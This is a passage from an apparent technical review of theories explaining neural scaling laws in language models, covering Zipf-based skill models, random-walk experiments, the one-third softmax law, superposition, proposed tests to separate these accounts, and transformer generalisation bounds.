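An older explanation, which Cagnetta and colleagues attribute to Michaud and colleagues (2023), is that predicting text takes many separate skills, whose frequencies follow something like Zipf's law. Suppose the $k$th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and that a model learns a skill after meeting it a fixed number of times. Training on $P$ tokens then teaches about $K\propto P^{1/(1+a)}$ skills. The remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

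$$\sum_{k>K}k^{-(1+a)}\;\propto\;K^{-a}\;\propto\;P^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

If the number of weights, $N$, limits the model instead, and the number of skills it can store is proportional to $N$, the loss falls as $N^{-a}$. In this simple version, the data and weight exponents therefore satisfy $\alpha_D=\alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$. Barkeshli and colleagues' fit to the Chinchilla data gives $\alpha_N=0.347$, which implies a data exponent of 0.26. This is close to the original estimate of 0.28 but well below the 0.37 from the re-analysis, so this test of the relation is inconclusive.

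In 2025 Dębowski derived a scaling law from Zipf's law by way of Hilberg's hypothesis. The Santa Fe process shows how such an argument can work. After $P$ statements, about $P^{1/\alpha}$ different facts have appeared, so the chance that the next fact is new falls as $P^{1/\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha=1+a$, this matches the formula for skills. Cagnetta and colleagues object that Dębowski's model is highly stylised and may not capture the long-range dependencies in real language.

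Zipf's law can also make the excess loss follow a power law in model size. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a predictor that uses only the current token and gives each token a fixed random vector. They derive how the excess loss depends on the width of the vectors, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent. Their predicted curves closely match experiments on two text collections.

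The main difficulty with skills is that nobody has a list of them, so researchers cannot count them the way they count words. As a result, they cannot yet measure $a$ for skills in a corpus as directly as they can measure $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a learning curve can follow a power law even when the data contain no power laws. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, and trained two-layer transformers to predict walks that move to a random neighbour at each step. They then trained the same kind of transformer on sources progressively closer to real text.

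| Training sequences | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Bigram source built from web text | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The data exponents in the last three rows are too close to rank, because each varied by 0.05 or more with network size. The exponent for web text also depended on the set-up, and was 0.51 with a different way of scaling the weights and a longer context.

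In a random walk, the next node depends only on the current one, so training on more text cannot make a longer context useful. The loss falls because the network improves its estimates of the transition probabilities. Estimating these by simple counting would give a power law with an exponent of 1, and nobody has explained why the transformers' exponent was 0.75.

This result doesn't refute the usable-context theory, which allows for a regime where slow learning within the context sets the exponent. But it means a power-law learning curve alone isn't evidence for any of these explanations.

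### Near-certain predictions and crowded vectors

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace the power law to the softmax. Many next tokens are almost certain, and a softmax can express near-certainty only with large differences between logits. Suppose a model already ranks the tokens correctly, but the overall scale $s$ of its logits is still too small. Most of the remaining loss comes from contexts in which the top two candidates are nearly tied, and the share of such contexts is proportional to $1/s$. The loss is then proportional to $1/s$ and its gradient to $1/s^2$, so during training

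$$\frac{ds}{d\tau}\propto\frac1{s^2},\qquad s\propto\tau^{1/3},\qquad \mathcal L-E\propto\tau^{-1/3},$$

where $\tau$ is training time weighted by the learning rate. If the model reads each text only once, time is proportional to data, so the data exponent is also 1/3, whatever the corpus.

In a one-layer network trained to copy another, the loss followed the law only when the target distributions were sharply peaked. With flat targets, it fell almost exponentially. In some runs with a penalty on large weights, the loss followed the law even though $s$ hardly grew, so the derivation does not cover every case. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax inside attention.

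Liu and Gore fitted the loss curves of four Pythia language models and got exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. They propose that Cagnetta and colleagues' lower values apply early in training, when predictions are still spread fairly evenly across possible next tokens, and that the one-third law applies later. This is possible, but the smaller networks were trained on the same text many times with tuned settings, so a shortage of training steps is unlikely to explain their losses.

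*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) addresses model size instead. A network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features' directions must overlap. When many directions share $m$ dimensions, the typical overlap is at least about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 1/64 for $m=4{,}096$. Each feature causes an error in another proportional to the square of their overlap, so the loss falls as $1/m$ across a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The paper did not study how loss depends on data, so its result could be compatible with any of the other accounts.

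### Observations that would separate the accounts

The usable-context theory and the one-third law differ most clearly on whether the exponent depends on the corpus. TinyStories and WikiText are a weak test because their predicted exponents are close together. A better test would use corpora with very different values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, such as computer code, and fit the irreducible loss separately for each one.

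Shuffling the sentences of a corpus would help show whether usable context or word frequencies set the exponent. Shuffling leaves every word as common as before but destroys most of the correlations between sentences. The exponent should change to match the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ if usable context sets it, and stay the same if word frequencies do. Either result could fit a theory of skills unless its supporters first specify which skills depend on the order of sentences.

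Loss at each context length provides another test of the two theories. In the usable-context theory, more training text first improves predictions from short contexts and then mainly those from longer ones. If the improvement comes from learning rare skills, predictions from short contexts should keep improving too, since a rare word can follow a short context. The matching learning curves favour the usable-context theory, but only for contexts of up to a few tens of tokens.

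Training on repeated text would test the one-third law. Liu and Gore argue that training is limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of text, so repeating a large and varied corpus should lower the loss in much the same way as new text does. Under the usable-context theory, repetition cannot reveal a correlation that is too weak to stand out in the sample.

### Guarantees from statistical learning theory

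Generalisation bounds take a different approach. They prove that a model's error on new data cannot exceed some limit, provided that the data come from a specified class of sources. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, proved such a bound for deep transformers with softmax attention. In their model of text, the next token is $w$ with probability proportional to

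$$\exp\big(g(\text{recent tokens})^\top\phi_1(w)+h(\text{recent tokens})^\top\phi_2(w)\big).$$

The vectors $\phi_1(w)$ and $\phi_2(w)$ represent the token $w$. The function $g$ is the same in every document and represents general regularities of the language. A new function $h$ is drawn for each document and represents its context. For example, if the context is friends meeting in a bar, "beer" is a likely word after "ordered a".

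A transformer can learn $g$ from all the documents together, but it has to infer $h$ from the current document. Exact matches are too rare to count, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 a given pair of tokens is expected only 0.000004 times in a document of 10,000 tokens. Kong and colleagues therefore assume that tokens with similar vectors lead to similar predictions. In their proof, they construct attention weights that average over what followed similar contexts earlier in the document, much like an induction head that uses partial matches. Their bound depends on the size of the network, the vocabulary, and the number and length of the documents.

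Unlike the usable-context formula, this is a theorem about complete transformers. But an upper limit doesn't predict a learning curve, since the actual error can be far smaller and can fall at a different rate. The bound also covers only the prediction of the last token in each document. The model of text is restrictive too. Once $h$ is known, the next token depends only on the last few tokens, so the model lacks the slow decay of correlations that sets $\beta$. The scores in the exponent stay within fixed limits, so the model cannot make most tokens nearly impossible, as they are in real text. Kong and colleagues call this model of text a starting point for analysis and don't intend it for generating text.
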